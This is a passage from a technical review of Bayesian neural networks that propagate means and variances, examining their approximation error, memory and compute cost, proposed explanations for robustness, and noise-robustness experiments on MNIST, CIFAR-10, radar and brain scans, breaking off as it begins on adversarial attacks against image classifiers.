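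An exact reference let Thompson and colleagues measure the error from the Gaussian assumption. They trained networks on data about the energy use of buildings. Each network had an ordinary hidden layer followed by a Bayesian one, and they applied several propagation methods to the same weights. At a width of 128 units, the total variation distance between the Gaussian from Wu and colleagues' method and the sampled distribution averaged 0.017. At the worst test input it was 0.064, so the probability of some event was off by 6.4 percentage points. The means were accurate, but the Gaussian gave too little probability to extreme values.

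The largest errors occurred where training data were scarce. In one test, Thompson and colleagues fitted a network with a Bayesian layer of 32 units to 30 noisy points on a sine curve, with a gap in the middle. All the methods agreed with sampling near the data. Inside the gap, both Gaussian methods understated the uncertainty, while the characteristic functions matched the samples. Thompson and colleagues explain that a few rarely active units can dominate the output, so the sum does not approach a Gaussian. A low average error can therefore hide variances that are too small on the unfamiliar inputs for which a warning matters most.

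The method is not exact for a stack of Bayesian layers, because units in the second layer share random inputs and so are not independent. An image classifier can use the method for its last hidden layer, on top of convolutional layers with fixed weights, but the method then represents no uncertainty about those weights. Thompson and colleagues also note that Wu and colleagues' method distorts the output distribution significantly after five layers, which fits the decline in the iris experiments.

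### Memory

A full covariance matrix for the 576 values of a 24 × 24 feature map has 576² = 331,776 entries. The MNIST network of Dera and colleagues has 32 kernels, so it needs 10.6 million entries per image, compared with 18,432 values in an ordinary network. At four bytes each, the entries take 42 megabytes per image, or 2.1 gigabytes for a training batch of 50. Sigma points add 1,152 vectors of 576 values for each kernel, which is another 21 million numbers per image if the program stores them all at once.

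The covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of positions. For a feature map of 224 × 224 positions, a common image size, it would need 2.5 billion entries for a single kernel. Transformers have the same problem. One layer of a standard vision transformer has 150,528 values, from 196 image patches with 768 values each. Storing only the covariances within each patch would multiply the memory by 768. A matrix for all the values would have 22.7 billion entries and take 91 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on the processors that Wieczorek and colleagues used.

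Keeping only variances about doubles the memory, since every weight and intermediate value needs a variance as well as a mean. The vision transformer has 85.9 million weights, so it would store 172 million numbers for them. An ensemble of five such networks would store 430 million. Sampling also needs the weight variances, but not the variances of the intermediate values.

### Run time

In Dera and colleagues' timings on MNIST, an ordinary network took 0.2 milliseconds per image, the first-order version 12 and the sigma-point version 26, which is 60 and 130 times as long. Their baseline with sampled weights took 0.3 milliseconds. If that is the time for one pass, 40 sampled passes would take as long as one pass of the first-order version. Dera and colleagues nevertheless describe the computational complexity of their methods as comparable to that of an ordinary network. They base this mainly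 on the small number of added parameters, which does not determine the number of calculations.

The overhead was smaller on radar images, where the networks received patches of only 8 × 8 pixels and a full covariance matrix has at most 4,096 entries per kernel. The first-order version took 1.9 times as long as the ordinary network on one radar data set and 6 times as long on the other. Dera and colleagues describe the same architecture for both, so something other than the calculation must also affect the timings. For CIFAR-10, they give no time for an ordinary network, but a network with dropout took 8 milliseconds per image, the first-order version 50 and the sigma-point version 115.

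Methods that store no covariance matrices are faster. The table gives run times relative to an ordinary network, except for CVP, where they are relative to one sampled pass.

| Method | Network | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, full covariances (Dera and colleagues) | One convolutional layer, MNIST | 60 |
| Sigma points (Dera and colleagues) | One convolutional layer, MNIST | 130 |
| First-order, variances only (Petersen and colleagues) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.9 |
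| Exact moments, variances only (Petersen and colleagues) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.1 |
| First-order, whole-network Jacobian (Petersen and colleagues) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 25 |
| CVP (Wieczorek and colleagues) | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.9 |
| CVP (Wieczorek and colleagues) | Five transformer benchmarks | 2.2 to 2.6 |

One would expect the layer rules to slow a pass by a factor between 2 and 3, since each convolution with uncertain weights and inputs becomes three convolutions. The method of Wu and colleagues tracks covariances at every layer, and its run time grows with the cube of the layer's width. Petersen and colleagues estimated that one pass through their MNIST network with this method would take as long as 12,500 ordinary passes.

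With the compute CVP uses, one could draw two or three samples of the weights, which is too few to estimate a variance accurately. For a Gaussian output, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from $M$ samples is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$, which is 100% for three samples and falls to 10% only at about 200. Sampling is more competitive with the methods that keep full covariances. In the iris networks with four ReLU layers and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, Gaussians fitted to 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 samples had overlaps of 0.81, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.95 with the true distribution. Petersen and colleagues' method did better, at 0.98. The main text of their paper gives 0.81 for 100 samples, but the supplement shows that this figure is for five.

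An ensemble of five networks needs five training runs and five passes per image. It requires no approximation inside the layers, and in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shen and colleagues it was more accurate than any single network. Variance-only propagation needs about half as much computation per image as the ensemble and 40% as much weight storage.

These timings all come from server hardware. Dera and colleagues used servers with 16 graphics processors, Petersen and colleagues an Nvidia V100, and Wieczorek and colleagues Nvidia A100s with specially compiled code. The ratios may differ on the small processors in cars, cameras and medical devices, where memory is often scarcer and software may not support the extra operations efficiently. Doubling the memory could be a greater obstacle on such devices than tripling the calculations.

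## Why might carrying uncertainty make a classifier more robust?

Dera and colleagues offer two reasons why their networks keep more accuracy than ordinary CNNs when noise or an attack alters the test images: the networks rely more on features they are confident about, and they produce smaller logits. Penalising the output variance may also help because, by the mathematics of propagation, it penalises the network's sensitivity to its input. Under the first-order rule, however, the variances don't affect the predicted class, which limits how much any of these reasons can explain.

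### Weighting features by confidence

Dera and colleagues (2019) attach a variance to every kernel in their network and interpret it as the confidence in the feature that the kernel detects. They hypothesise that, because the variances pass from layer to layer, the network weighs features by this confidence and therefore resists noise and attacks better. They did not test this hypothesis by removing the variances from a trained network.

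Their equations show what such a test would find. For a network with one convolutional layer, activation $\psi$, max-pooling, one fully connected layer and a softmax, the means are

$$\mu_z = Xm, \quad \mu_g = \psi(\mu_z), \quad \mu_p = \text{pool}(\mu_g), \quad \mu_{f_i} = m_i^\top \mu_p, \quad \mu_y = \text{softmax}(\mu_f)$$

None of these formulas contains a variance. Each step is the same as in the mean network, and its result is the only input to the next step. Further convolutions follow the same pattern as the fully connected layer. Batch normalisation rescales the mean by constants, and a skip connection adds $\mu_x$ to the block's output at $\mu_x$. The predicted class is therefore the same as the mean network's on every image, whether clean, noisy or attacked.

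First-order propagation cannot reduce the influence of an unreliable feature at test time. The extra computation adds only an output variance and leaves the predicted class unchanged. An attacker can ignore the variances, because any image that fools the mean network also fools the full one. Any accuracy that first-order networks gain under noise or attack must come from the mean weights learned in training.

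Confidence could still affect those weights during training. The variance of a class score includes the term $m_i^\top \Sigma_b m_i$. When the features are independent, this term is the sum of each feature's variance times its squared mean weight. Suppose two features each have mean 1, with variances of 0.01 and 0.09, and their weights must add to 1. Equal weights give a variance of 0.025. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.009, the lowest possible value. An objective that rewards a small output variance would therefore put more weight on the more certain feature.

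This version of the explanation is weaker than the original. The preference is fixed once training ends, so the network cannot adjust when noise spoils a normally reliable feature in a particular image. The variances also don't measure how much a kernel amplifies noise. Pixel noise of variance $s$ adds $s\lVert m \rVert^2$ to the variance of a kernel's true output, where $\lVert m \rVert^2$ is the sum of its squared mean weights. That term does not depend on the kernel's own variance, so a kernel with large, well-determined weights counts as confident but amplifies noise the most.

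### Rules that let the variance change the mean

The constraint does not apply to exact-moment and sigma-point rules. For example, take two classes whose scores each come from a single ReLU with weight 1. The first ReLU's input has a mean of 0.12 and almost no variance, and the second's has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0624. The mean network picks the first class, by 0.12 to 0.10. Under the exact-moment rule, the second ReLU's output mean is 0.158, so the second class wins.

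The more uncertain feature gains influence here, which is the opposite of what the feature-weighting explanation requires. This happens because ReLU is convex (it never curves downwards), and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average input. Raising the second ReLU's input variance to 1 would raise its output mean to 0.451. The same holds for both activation functions that Dera and colleagues used, because the exponential linear unit they used for CIFAR-10 is also convex and their sigma points average a function over symmetric pairs around the mean. With a saturating function such as tanh, variance instead pulls the average towards zero. The next layer's weights can turn a larger activation into evidence for or against a class, but the activation rule itself does not discount uncertain features.

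Wieczorek and colleagues measured the test-time effect by applying several prediction methods to the same trained weights. On ImageNet, the mean network and the linearised method both reached 77.2% accuracy, and CVP, which uses exact moments, reached 77.5%. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the figures were 87.2%, 87.2% and 88.1%. These results are for clean images, and CVP's fitted scaling factors may account for part of its gain. A small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 showed a slight difference even for the linearised method, 79.8% against 79.9%, probably because of the output step. Averaging the softmax over sampled logits can change which of three or more classes has the highest probability, so a first-order network predicts the same class as the mean network only if its softmax rule preserves that class.

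### Logit squeezing

In the 2021 paper, Dera and colleagues link their networks' robustness to logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on large logits to the training loss. They cite Shafahi and colleagues, who found that a heavy penalty made a model more robust than training on attacked images did. Dera and colleagues include no such penalty in their own objective, but they conjecture that propagating the variance during training has the same effect.

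Smaller logits are not enough to make a classifier robust. Dividing every logit by ten leaves the predicted class unchanged on every image, including noisy and attacked ones. What matters is the gap between the top two logits relative to how fast that gap changes with the pixels. If the network is roughly linear near an image, the distance to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{z_a - z_b}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_a - z_b) \rVert}$$

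where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the two logits and the denominator is the length of the gap's gradient. Uniform squeezing shrinks both parts by the same factor. Training under a logit penalty could still increase the distance, but one would have to measure the ratio to know.

The evidence from Dera and colleagues is a set of MNIST histograms in which the propagating networks' logits fall as the attack grows stronger. The text describes these as logits of the predicted class, but the caption refers to the correct class. If the caption is right, the fall is unsurprising, because an attack succeeds by lowering the correct class's score relative to another's. A simpler explanation for the small logits in the 2019 version is that its loss fits the last layer's scores directly to ones and zeros. An ordinary network trained with squared error on its scores would also have small logits.

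Dera and colleagues note that later work found logit squeezing may not reflect a model's true robustness. It can distort the loss surface so that an attacker with full access to the model follows useless gradients, a defect known as gradient masking. They compare different kinds of attack to check for gradient masking, but this tests whether the robustness is real, not whether smaller logits cause it.

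### Penalising sensitivity to the input

The remaining explanation has the firmest mathematical basis. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSP-Reg*, a study of classifiers that must work on unfamiliar kinds of images, write the first-order output covariance as a sum of two parts:

$$\text{Cov}[y] \approx J \Sigma_x J^\top + J_\theta \Sigma_\theta J_\theta^\top$$

Here $J$ contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the pixels, and $J_\theta$ contains those with respect to the weights. If every pixel has independent noise of small variance $s$, the first part is $s\,JJ^\top$. Its trace is the total output variance due to this noise, and equals $s$ times the sum of the squared slopes in $J$, or $s\lVert J \rVert_F^2$. A training loss that penalises this variance pushes the network towards outputs that change little when the pixels change.

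Adding noise to the training images has nearly the same effect, as Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved. For squared error, he expanded the network's output to second order in the noise and averaged. Terms linear in the noise vanish because its mean is zero. Two terms remain, one with the squared slopes and one with the network's curvature multiplied by its error. At the minimum of the loss the errors average out to approximately zero, so the curvature term drops out and the noise adds only

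$$\frac{s}{2} \lVert J \rVert_F^2$$

averaged over the images. This is half the total variance from first-order propagation. The result holds for small noise, a large data set and a network flexible enough to fit the average label. Tikhonov regularization is the general name for penalties of this kind, which favour smooth functions.

For cross-entropy with independent outputs between 0 and 1, Bishop found that the penalty divides each squared slope by $y(1-y)$, where $y$ is the output. In terms of the logit that produces $y$, the penalty is the logit's squared slope times $y(1-y)$. That factor is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so noise does little to reduce the logit's slope for images the network already classifies confidently.

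The same slopes determine how much random noise and attacks change the logits, but attacks have a much larger effect. Suppose that the gap between the top two logits of a digit image has a slope of 0.1 for each of the 784 pixels. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel changes the gap with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.28. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. With a shift of 0.1, it can move the gap by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. Halving all the slopes halves both effects, so the attack can still move the gap by 28 times the standard deviation that the noise causes.

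Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalised $\lVert J \rVert_F^2$ directly, without noise or distributions. They trained a version of LeNet on MNIST, with these results on clean test images:

| Training | Accuracy | Size of the Jacobian, $\lVert J \rVert_F$ |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
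| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |

The Jacobian penalty gave the best accuracy under random noise. It also did better than training on weakly attacked images against projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps, and against a stronger attack. Training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as long as usual.

Weight decay alone reduced the Jacobian sevenfold. It could also explain part of the advantage of the networks of Dera and colleagues, because the divergence from their prior contains the same penalty on squared mean weights, and their training details mention no weight decay for the ordinary CNN. Hoffman and colleagues caution that weight decay smooths the decision boundaries without necessarily moving them away from the images. Results with Bayes by Backprop, which has a prior but does not propagate variances, also suggest that the penalty does not explain the whole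 advantage. Under the weakest attack on MNIST, Bayes by Backprop reached 91.5% accuracy, close to the first-order version's 96.6% and far above the ordinary CNN's 58.7%, but it fell far behind under stronger attacks.

The sensitivity penalty applies only indirectly to Dera and colleagues' networks, because they treat the image as fixed and $\Sigma_x$ is zero. The part of the variance that comes from the weights can still exert some pressure on the slopes. In a fully connected first layer whose weights have variance $\sigma^2$, those weights contribute

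$$\sigma^2 \lVert x \rVert^2 \lVert J_z \rVert_F^2$$

to the output variance, where $J_z$ contains the slopes with respect to the layer's outputs. The slopes with respect to the pixels are $J = J_z M$, with $M$ the matrix of mean weights, so reducing $J_z$ tends to reduce $J$. The link is looser for a convolution, where contributions from different positions can cancel. The Gaussian score also pushes the variance towards the squared error instead of always downwards, so it favours smaller slopes mainly on images that the network fits well.

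Petersen and colleagues offer a more direct test, because they train with propagated pixel noise. Their loss uses the probability that the correct class's score exceeds each other score:

$$P(z_a > z_b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\sigma_{ab}}}\right)$$

With first-order propagation of independent pixel noise, the denominator is the noise's standard deviation times the length of the gap's gradient. The fraction is then the distance to the decision boundary described in the previous section, in units of the noise's standard deviation, and shrinking the logits does not improve it. On MNIST, under a PGD attack of up to 16/255 per pixel, Petersen and colleagues report 85% accuracy for networks trained this way with full covariances and 14% for networks trained with cross-entropy. The means are the same as in an ordinary network with the same weights, so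 the gain must come from the weights learned in training. Moment matching with a Dirichlet output gave no gain in the same test, even though its means depend on the variance. The loss also differed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the covariances.

The covariance of the noise also affects robustness. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) took a trained network for small images of clothing and measured how its second-layer activations changed when they altered the pixels. They then added Gaussian noise with the same covariance as those changes to that layer and retrained only the later layers, on clean images. At the same average noise strength, accuracy under an automated version of PGD with a bound of 0.10 was 54% with the full covariance, 37% with only the variances and 26% with equal variances everywhere.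 When the noise was added to the first layer instead, accuracy was higher with only the variances (56%) than with the full covariance (49%).

A covariance measured from Gaussian pixel noise protected against attacks about as well as one measured from the attacks. For small noise, the Gaussian covariance is the average of $s\,JJ^\top$ over the training images, where $s$ is the noise variance and $J$ is the network's Jacobian up to the second layer, which is what input propagation computes. But the benefit was much smaller against an attack that does not use gradients, and stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images.

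### Separating training from prediction

No comparison in Dera and colleagues' two papers separates the effect of training from that of prediction. The following ones would:

| Comparison | Effect it would isolate |
|---|---|
| The trained network with and without variances at test time | Propagation during prediction |
| The same training with the output covariance held constant | Variances in the training loss |
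| An ordinary CNN with a matching penalty on squared weights | Weight decay from the prior |
| An ordinary CNN with a penalty that gives equally small logits | Logit squeezing |
| An ordinary CNN trained on noisy images | Smoothness |

With the first-order rule, removing the variances at test time cannot change any predicted class, so a difference would mean the code has an error. This test is more informative for the sigma-point version, which reached 66.1% accuracy under the strongest FGSM attack on MNIST, against 51.6% for the first-order version. Dera and colleagues generally credit the sigma-point version's greater robustness to its better approximation. But they trained the two networks separately, so the better approximation may have produced different mean weights, changed the predictions at test time, or both.

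## Do these networks keep their accuracy when noise is added to images?

Dera and colleagues added Gaussian noise to digits, photographs, radar images and brain scans, and their networks stayed more accurate than the alternatives on all four. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the researchers report one score per network and say little about how they tuned the alternatives. Their comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, an ordinary network trained on noisy images.

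### Handwritten digits

The MNIST network has one convolutional layer with 32 kernels of 5 × 5 weights, a ReLU, one max-pooling layer and one fully connected layer. Dera and colleagues trained it for four passes through the training data, then added noise with a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 to every pixel of the test images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.3 means a standard deviation of 0.55, more than half the difference between black and white.

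| Noise variance | Standard deviation | Sigma points | First-order | Bayes by Backprop | Ordinary CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 95.1% | 94.1% | 86.4% | 79.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 86.7% | 84.6% | 76.7% | 70.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 74.8% | 73.4% | 63.8% | 55.9% |

The four networks are almost equally accurate on clean digits. At a noise variance of 0.1, the ordinary CNN misclassifies about one digit in five, four times as many as the sigma-point version.

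Because the first-order version always predicts the same class as its mean network, an ordinary CNN with those mean weights would also reach 73.4% at the strongest noise level. This small architecture can therefore be much more robust to noise than ordinary training made it. A training method that needed less compute and found equally good weights would give the same accuracy at the ordinary CNN's speed.

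Kernels differ greatly in how much noise they let through. At a standard deviation of 0.55, a kernel that averages 25 pixels reduces the noise to 0.11, while one that subtracts a pixel from its neighbour increases it to 0.78. Training on clean images does not directly favour the averaging kernel, but the penalty on divergence from the prior does, as ordinary weight decay would, because the kernel's squared weights sum to 0.04, against 2 for the subtracting kernel.

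### Colour photographs

The CIFAR-10 network has six convolutional layers, each followed by an exponential linear unit. These layers have 32, 32, 64, 64, 128 and 128 kernels, all 3 × 3. The network also has three max-pooling layers and one fully connected layer. Training took 250 passes through the data. Dera and colleagues give the noise level as a "highest conceivable value", which they define as three standard deviations, so their highest level, 0.1, is a standard deviation of 0.033.

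If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 8.5 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, which would look like slight grain. It is one sixteenth of the strongest noise in the MNIST test. On the other common pixel scales, the same number would mean even milder noise.

| Standard deviation | In steps of 1/255 | Sigma points | First-order | Bayes-CNN | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92.5% | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
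| 0.0033 | 0.85 | 92.3% | 91.4% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| 0.017 | 4.25 | 91.9% | 90.9% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| 0.033 | 8.5 | 90.1% | 89.1% | 85.2% | 86.0% |

At the highest noise level, the sigma-point version loses 2.4 percentage points of accuracy and the first-order version loses 2.7. Bayes-CNN, which samples its weights, loses 6.9, and the dropout network loses 5.5. The comparison does not include an ordinary CNN.

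Bayes-CNN loses 5.1 points of accuracy at the weakest noise level and only 1.8 more when the noise is ten times as strong. This is surprising, because in the two propagating networks the strongest noise causes most of the loss. The weakest noise is also smaller than one brightness step, so rounding the noisy images back to whole steps would leave about 44% of pixel values unchanged. Something other than the noise, such as a difference between the clean and noisy test runs, may account for part of Bayes-CNN's loss.

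### Different losses at the same noise level

Carannante and colleagues, who draw samples at each activation function, ran similar tests. On MNIST with a noise variance of 0.2, their network reached 86%, against 85% for the first-order version. On CIFAR-10 they used the same layout of layers as the 2021 paper and its middle noise level, a standard deviation of 0.017. The accuracy on clean and noisy photographs was:

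| Network | Dera and colleagues | Carannante and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma points | 92.5% → 91.9% | not tested |
| Sampling at activations | not tested | 86% → 85% |
| First-order | 91.8% → 90.9% | 86% → 82% |
| Bayes-CNN | 92.1% → 86.8% | 85% → 77% |
| Dropout | 91.5% → 87.2% | 86% → 75% |

In the tests by Carannante and colleagues, noise lowers the dropout network's accuracy by 11 points and the first-order version's by 4. In the 2021 paper, the dropout network loses only 4.3 points. Clean accuracy also differs by about six points between the papers, so their training must have differed. Training details therefore seem to affect noise robustness about as much as the choice of method does. The ranking of the methods is more stable, with the propagating networks ahead in both papers.

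The MNIST scores that the three papers report for the two competing networks probably come from a single set of runs, so they don't provide a second measurement. Dera and colleagues' 2019 paper lists 86%, 76% and 63% for Bayes by Backprop at the three noise levels, and 79%, 70% and 55% for the ordinary CNN. These are the 2021 scores with the decimals cut off, and Carannante and colleagues give the same numbers for the two levels they tested. The three papers also share several authors.

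### Radar images and brain scans

The radar test uses one image of farmland at Flevoland in the Netherlands. The networks have two convolutional layers and classify 8 × 8 pixel patches into 15 types of ground cover. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, Dera and colleagues report 78.1% accuracy for the sigma-point version, 77.8% for the first-order version and 69.9% for an ordinary CNN. Without noise, all three score between 96.2% and 96.7%. The training and test patches come from the same image, so accuracy, especially without noise, may be lower on a radar image of another place.

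The brain tumour networks have six convolutional layers and label small patches of magnetic resonance scans. The Dice coefficient measures their accuracy. It is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size, so a perfect match scores 1. The added noise has a standard deviation of only 0.017.

| Tumour region | Sigma points | First-order | Ordinary CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
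| Complete | 0.853 → 0.831 | 0.808 → 0.806 | 0.781 → 0.669 |
| Core | 0.819 → 0.807 | 0.746 → 0.745 | 0.651 → 0.519 |
| Enhancing | 0.837 → 0.817 | 0.742 → 0.739 | 0.752 → 0.557 |

The first-order version hardly changes, while the ordinary CNN loses up to 0.195. However, the sigma-point version is 0.168 ahead on the tumour core before any noise is added. The ordinary CNN follows a design from earlier work by another group, and a gap this large on clean scans suggests the networks differ in more than their response to noise.

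### Choosing the noise to assume in training

Petersen and colleagues propagate uncertainty in the pixels, so they must choose how much noise to assume during training. They trained a separate CNN for each assumed standard deviation, from $10^{-9}$ to $10^4$. They tested the networks on images with actual noise of standard deviation 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and clipped the noisy pixel values to the original range. Each network had two convolutional layers, with 64 and 128 kernels, and a final layer for the ten classes.

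On MNIST, the networks trained with propagated noise and the pairwise loss were substantially more robust than those trained with cross-entropy. Petersen and colleagues show the results as curves averaged over three runs, without a table of accuracies. For each method, assumed values worked well across a range of four to six orders of magnitude, so a rough choice is enough.

The assumed standard deviation of the noise is better understood as a setting for how far training pushes the decision boundary away from the images, since pixels between 0 and 1 cannot have noise with a standard deviation of 10,000. Under the pairwise loss with full covariances, the computed probability that the correct class beats another class reaches 99.9% once the boundary is 3.1 assumed standard deviations away. The loss can hardly fall after that, so training stops pushing the boundary at a distance of about 0.03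 when the assumed value is 0.01, and at about 1.5 when it is 0.5.

The best assumed variance also depends on the kind of corruption. When the networks propagated only variances, small assumed variances made them robust to random noise, but robustness to attacks required large ones. A user would need noisy validation images to choose the value, and anyone who can produce those can also train an ordinary network on noisy images. Petersen and colleagues do not compare their networks with one trained this way.

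### Repeated runs and tuning

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets each contain 10,000 images, so at 75% accuracy the standard error from the choice of test images is about 0.4 percentage points. This is far less than the first-order version's 9.6-point lead over Bayes by Backprop at the highest MNIST noise. But retraining the same network from different random starting weights also changes its accuracy. Dera and colleagues give no repeated runs or error bars for accuracy, so the size of this variation is unknown. It could explain the sigma-point version's 1.4-point lead over the first-order version, although the sigma-point version is ahead in every noise test in the paper.

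It is also unclear whether the competing networks were tuned equally. Dera and colleagues give learning rates and training lengths for their own networks but do not describe a search for good settings for the others. In the radar experiment, they chose different learning rates for their two versions and gave none for the ordinary CNN. They also do not state how many weight samples they averaged for each Bayes by Backprop prediction. If they used only one, their results understate how well that method can perform.

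The code is public, but no independent group appears to have published a replication of these noise experiments.

### When averaging over the weights makes noise worse

Independent work on other Bayesian networks shows that weight uncertainty alone does not protect against noise. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior of small networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow reference method. The Bayesian networks were more accurate than ordinary ones on clean CIFAR-10 images, but less accurate under each of the four kinds of random noise tested. They also did poorly on MNIST under Gaussian noise, with every prior the researchers tried.

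The cause is that the training data leave some weights undetermined. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in every training example, so the weights that multiply them never affect the training loss, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Noise makes these pixels nonzero, and the random weights pass the noise to the next layer. Suppose 100 such pixels receive noise of standard deviation 0.5 and the prior variance is 0.01. In a fully connected first layer, they add a random term to every unit with variance 100 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25, or standard deviation 0.5. Ordinary training with weight decay sets these weights to zero, so noise in these pixels has no effect.

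A convolutional kernel moves across the whole image, so none of its weights multiplies only black pixels. But the same problem arises when some combination of neighbouring pixels is constant in all the training patches. Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the MNIST training images vary least. Only the ordinary network remained accurate. The ordinary and Bayesian networks were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

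They also designed a prior that gives the first layer's weights little variance along directions in which the data barely vary. This prior greatly improved accuracy under noise for fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. It helped little for convolutional networks on MNIST, the combination that Dera and colleagues tested, without a further change to the prior.

First-order propagation avoids this failure because it predicts with the mean weights, and the prior pulls the mean of a weight that the data do not determine to zero. Propagation with exact moments or sigma points is not guaranteed to avoid it. Izmailov and colleagues also note that cruder approximations, including mean-field variational inference and dropout, perform well when test images differ from training images. This agrees with the MNIST results, where Bayes by Backprop beat the ordinary CNN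 at every noise level. Representing weight uncertainty more accurately can therefore make a classifier less robust to noise.

### Training on noisy images

Noise augmentation adds random noise to the training images, usually drawing new noise each time an image is used. This adds almost no computation to training and none to prediction. Noise augmentation is also the natural comparison for these networks on theoretical grounds, because Bishop showed that training with small input noise has nearly the same effect as penalizing the propagated output variance.

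One study does compare a form of moment propagation with noise augmentation. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, add a second term to the training loss, which penalises errors in the network's average output under Gaussian pixel noise:

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\, \ell\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x+n)], y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, whose weights are fixed numbers, $\ell$ is the loss, $n$ is the noise and $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term. To estimate the average output, the method computes the mean and variance of the first convolution's output, applies the exact-moment rule to the first ReLU, and passes only the resulting mean through the rest of the network. This takes one extra pass per training image.

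Noise augmentation minimises the average loss over noisy images, whereas the new term minimises the loss of the average output. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the loss of the average output is never larger than the average loss. For example, if noise produces logit gaps of 4 and −2 equally often in a two-class problem, the losses are 0.02 and 2.13, which average 1.07, but the loss at the average gap of 1 is only 0.31. The new term therefore penalises the network less for misclassifying some noisy versions of an image.

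Alfadly and colleagues tested LeNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on the two CIFAR sets. They augmented the training data with 2, 6, 11 or 21 noisy copies of each image. Their score is the share of test images whose predicted class stays the same under noise, averaged over noise standard deviations from 0 to 0.5. The score doesn't depend on whether that class is correct, so a network that predicted the same class for every image would score 100%. To exclude such networks, they compared only those whose accuracy on noise-free images was close to that of a normally trained network.

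With LeNet on MNIST, the method matched augmentation with 21 copies. On CIFAR-10 it scored twice as high as the best augmented network, and on CIFAR-100 it was about 5% better. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the best augmented network scored lower than one trained without any noise.

These results probably understate what augmentation can do. Training on noise should not normally make predictions less stable under the same kind of noise, so the AlexNet result suggests a poor setup. Alfadly and colleagues suspect that the balance between clean and noisy images was the problem. Their method also had more chances to succeed, because with LeNet they tried 63 combinations per data set (seven values of $\alpha$ and nine noise levels), against 20 for augmentation, and reported the best network of each kind. The limit on clean accuracy also excluded networks trained on strong noise, though a user who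 expects noisy images might prefer them.

There is little recent evidence on noise augmentation. *Variational Bayesian Pseudo-Coreset* (2025) describes a method that condenses a training set into a few artificial images per class for training Bayesian networks. The paper adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 during training, citing a 2020 finding by Rusak and colleagues that such noise improves robustness to various corruptions. Leaving out the noise lowered performance overall on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experiment shows that noise augmentation is still in use, but it does not compare moment propagation with an ordinary classifier trained on full-size data.

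No published experiment appears to compare an ordinary CNN trained with noise to the networks of Dera and colleagues at the same noise levels. On MNIST, this comparison would take only four passes through the training data.

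## Do these networks withstand adversarial attacks?

Dera and colleagues report that their networks classify about 70% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under an attack that reduces a plain ResNet's accuracy to 13.8%. They trained none of these networks on attacked images. But several details of the test suggest that the attack was weak, so the high score may not be due to robustness. Similar claims for other Bayesian networks failed when researchers repeated the tests with correct attacks.

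### How the attacks work

In the usual tests, an attacker may change no pixel of an image $x$ by more than a bound $\epsilon$. FGSM moves every pixel by the full bound in the direction that raises the loss $L$ for the correct class $y$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

A single step works well only if the slope at the original image is a good guide to the loss further away. PGD instead takes many steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

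$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big[x_t + \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\big]$$

If a pixel has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ resets it to the nearest allowed value. With the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel can reach the limit in four steps, and the remaining steps can correct the direction.

Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network predicts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one class and lowers the loss for that class instead.

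In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and computes its gradients directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered images against a substitute network and then applies them to the real one. Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs. The Square attack, for example, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

Gradient masking makes a white-box attack fail against a model that is not robust. Suppose a network's correct logit is 200 above all the others. In 32-bit arithmetic, the other classes' softmax probabilities round to zero, and the gradient of the loss is then exactly zero. FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged, so the network appears perfectly robust. Dividing all its logits by 100 would restore the gradient without changing any predicted class, and the attack might then succeed on every image.

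### The reported results

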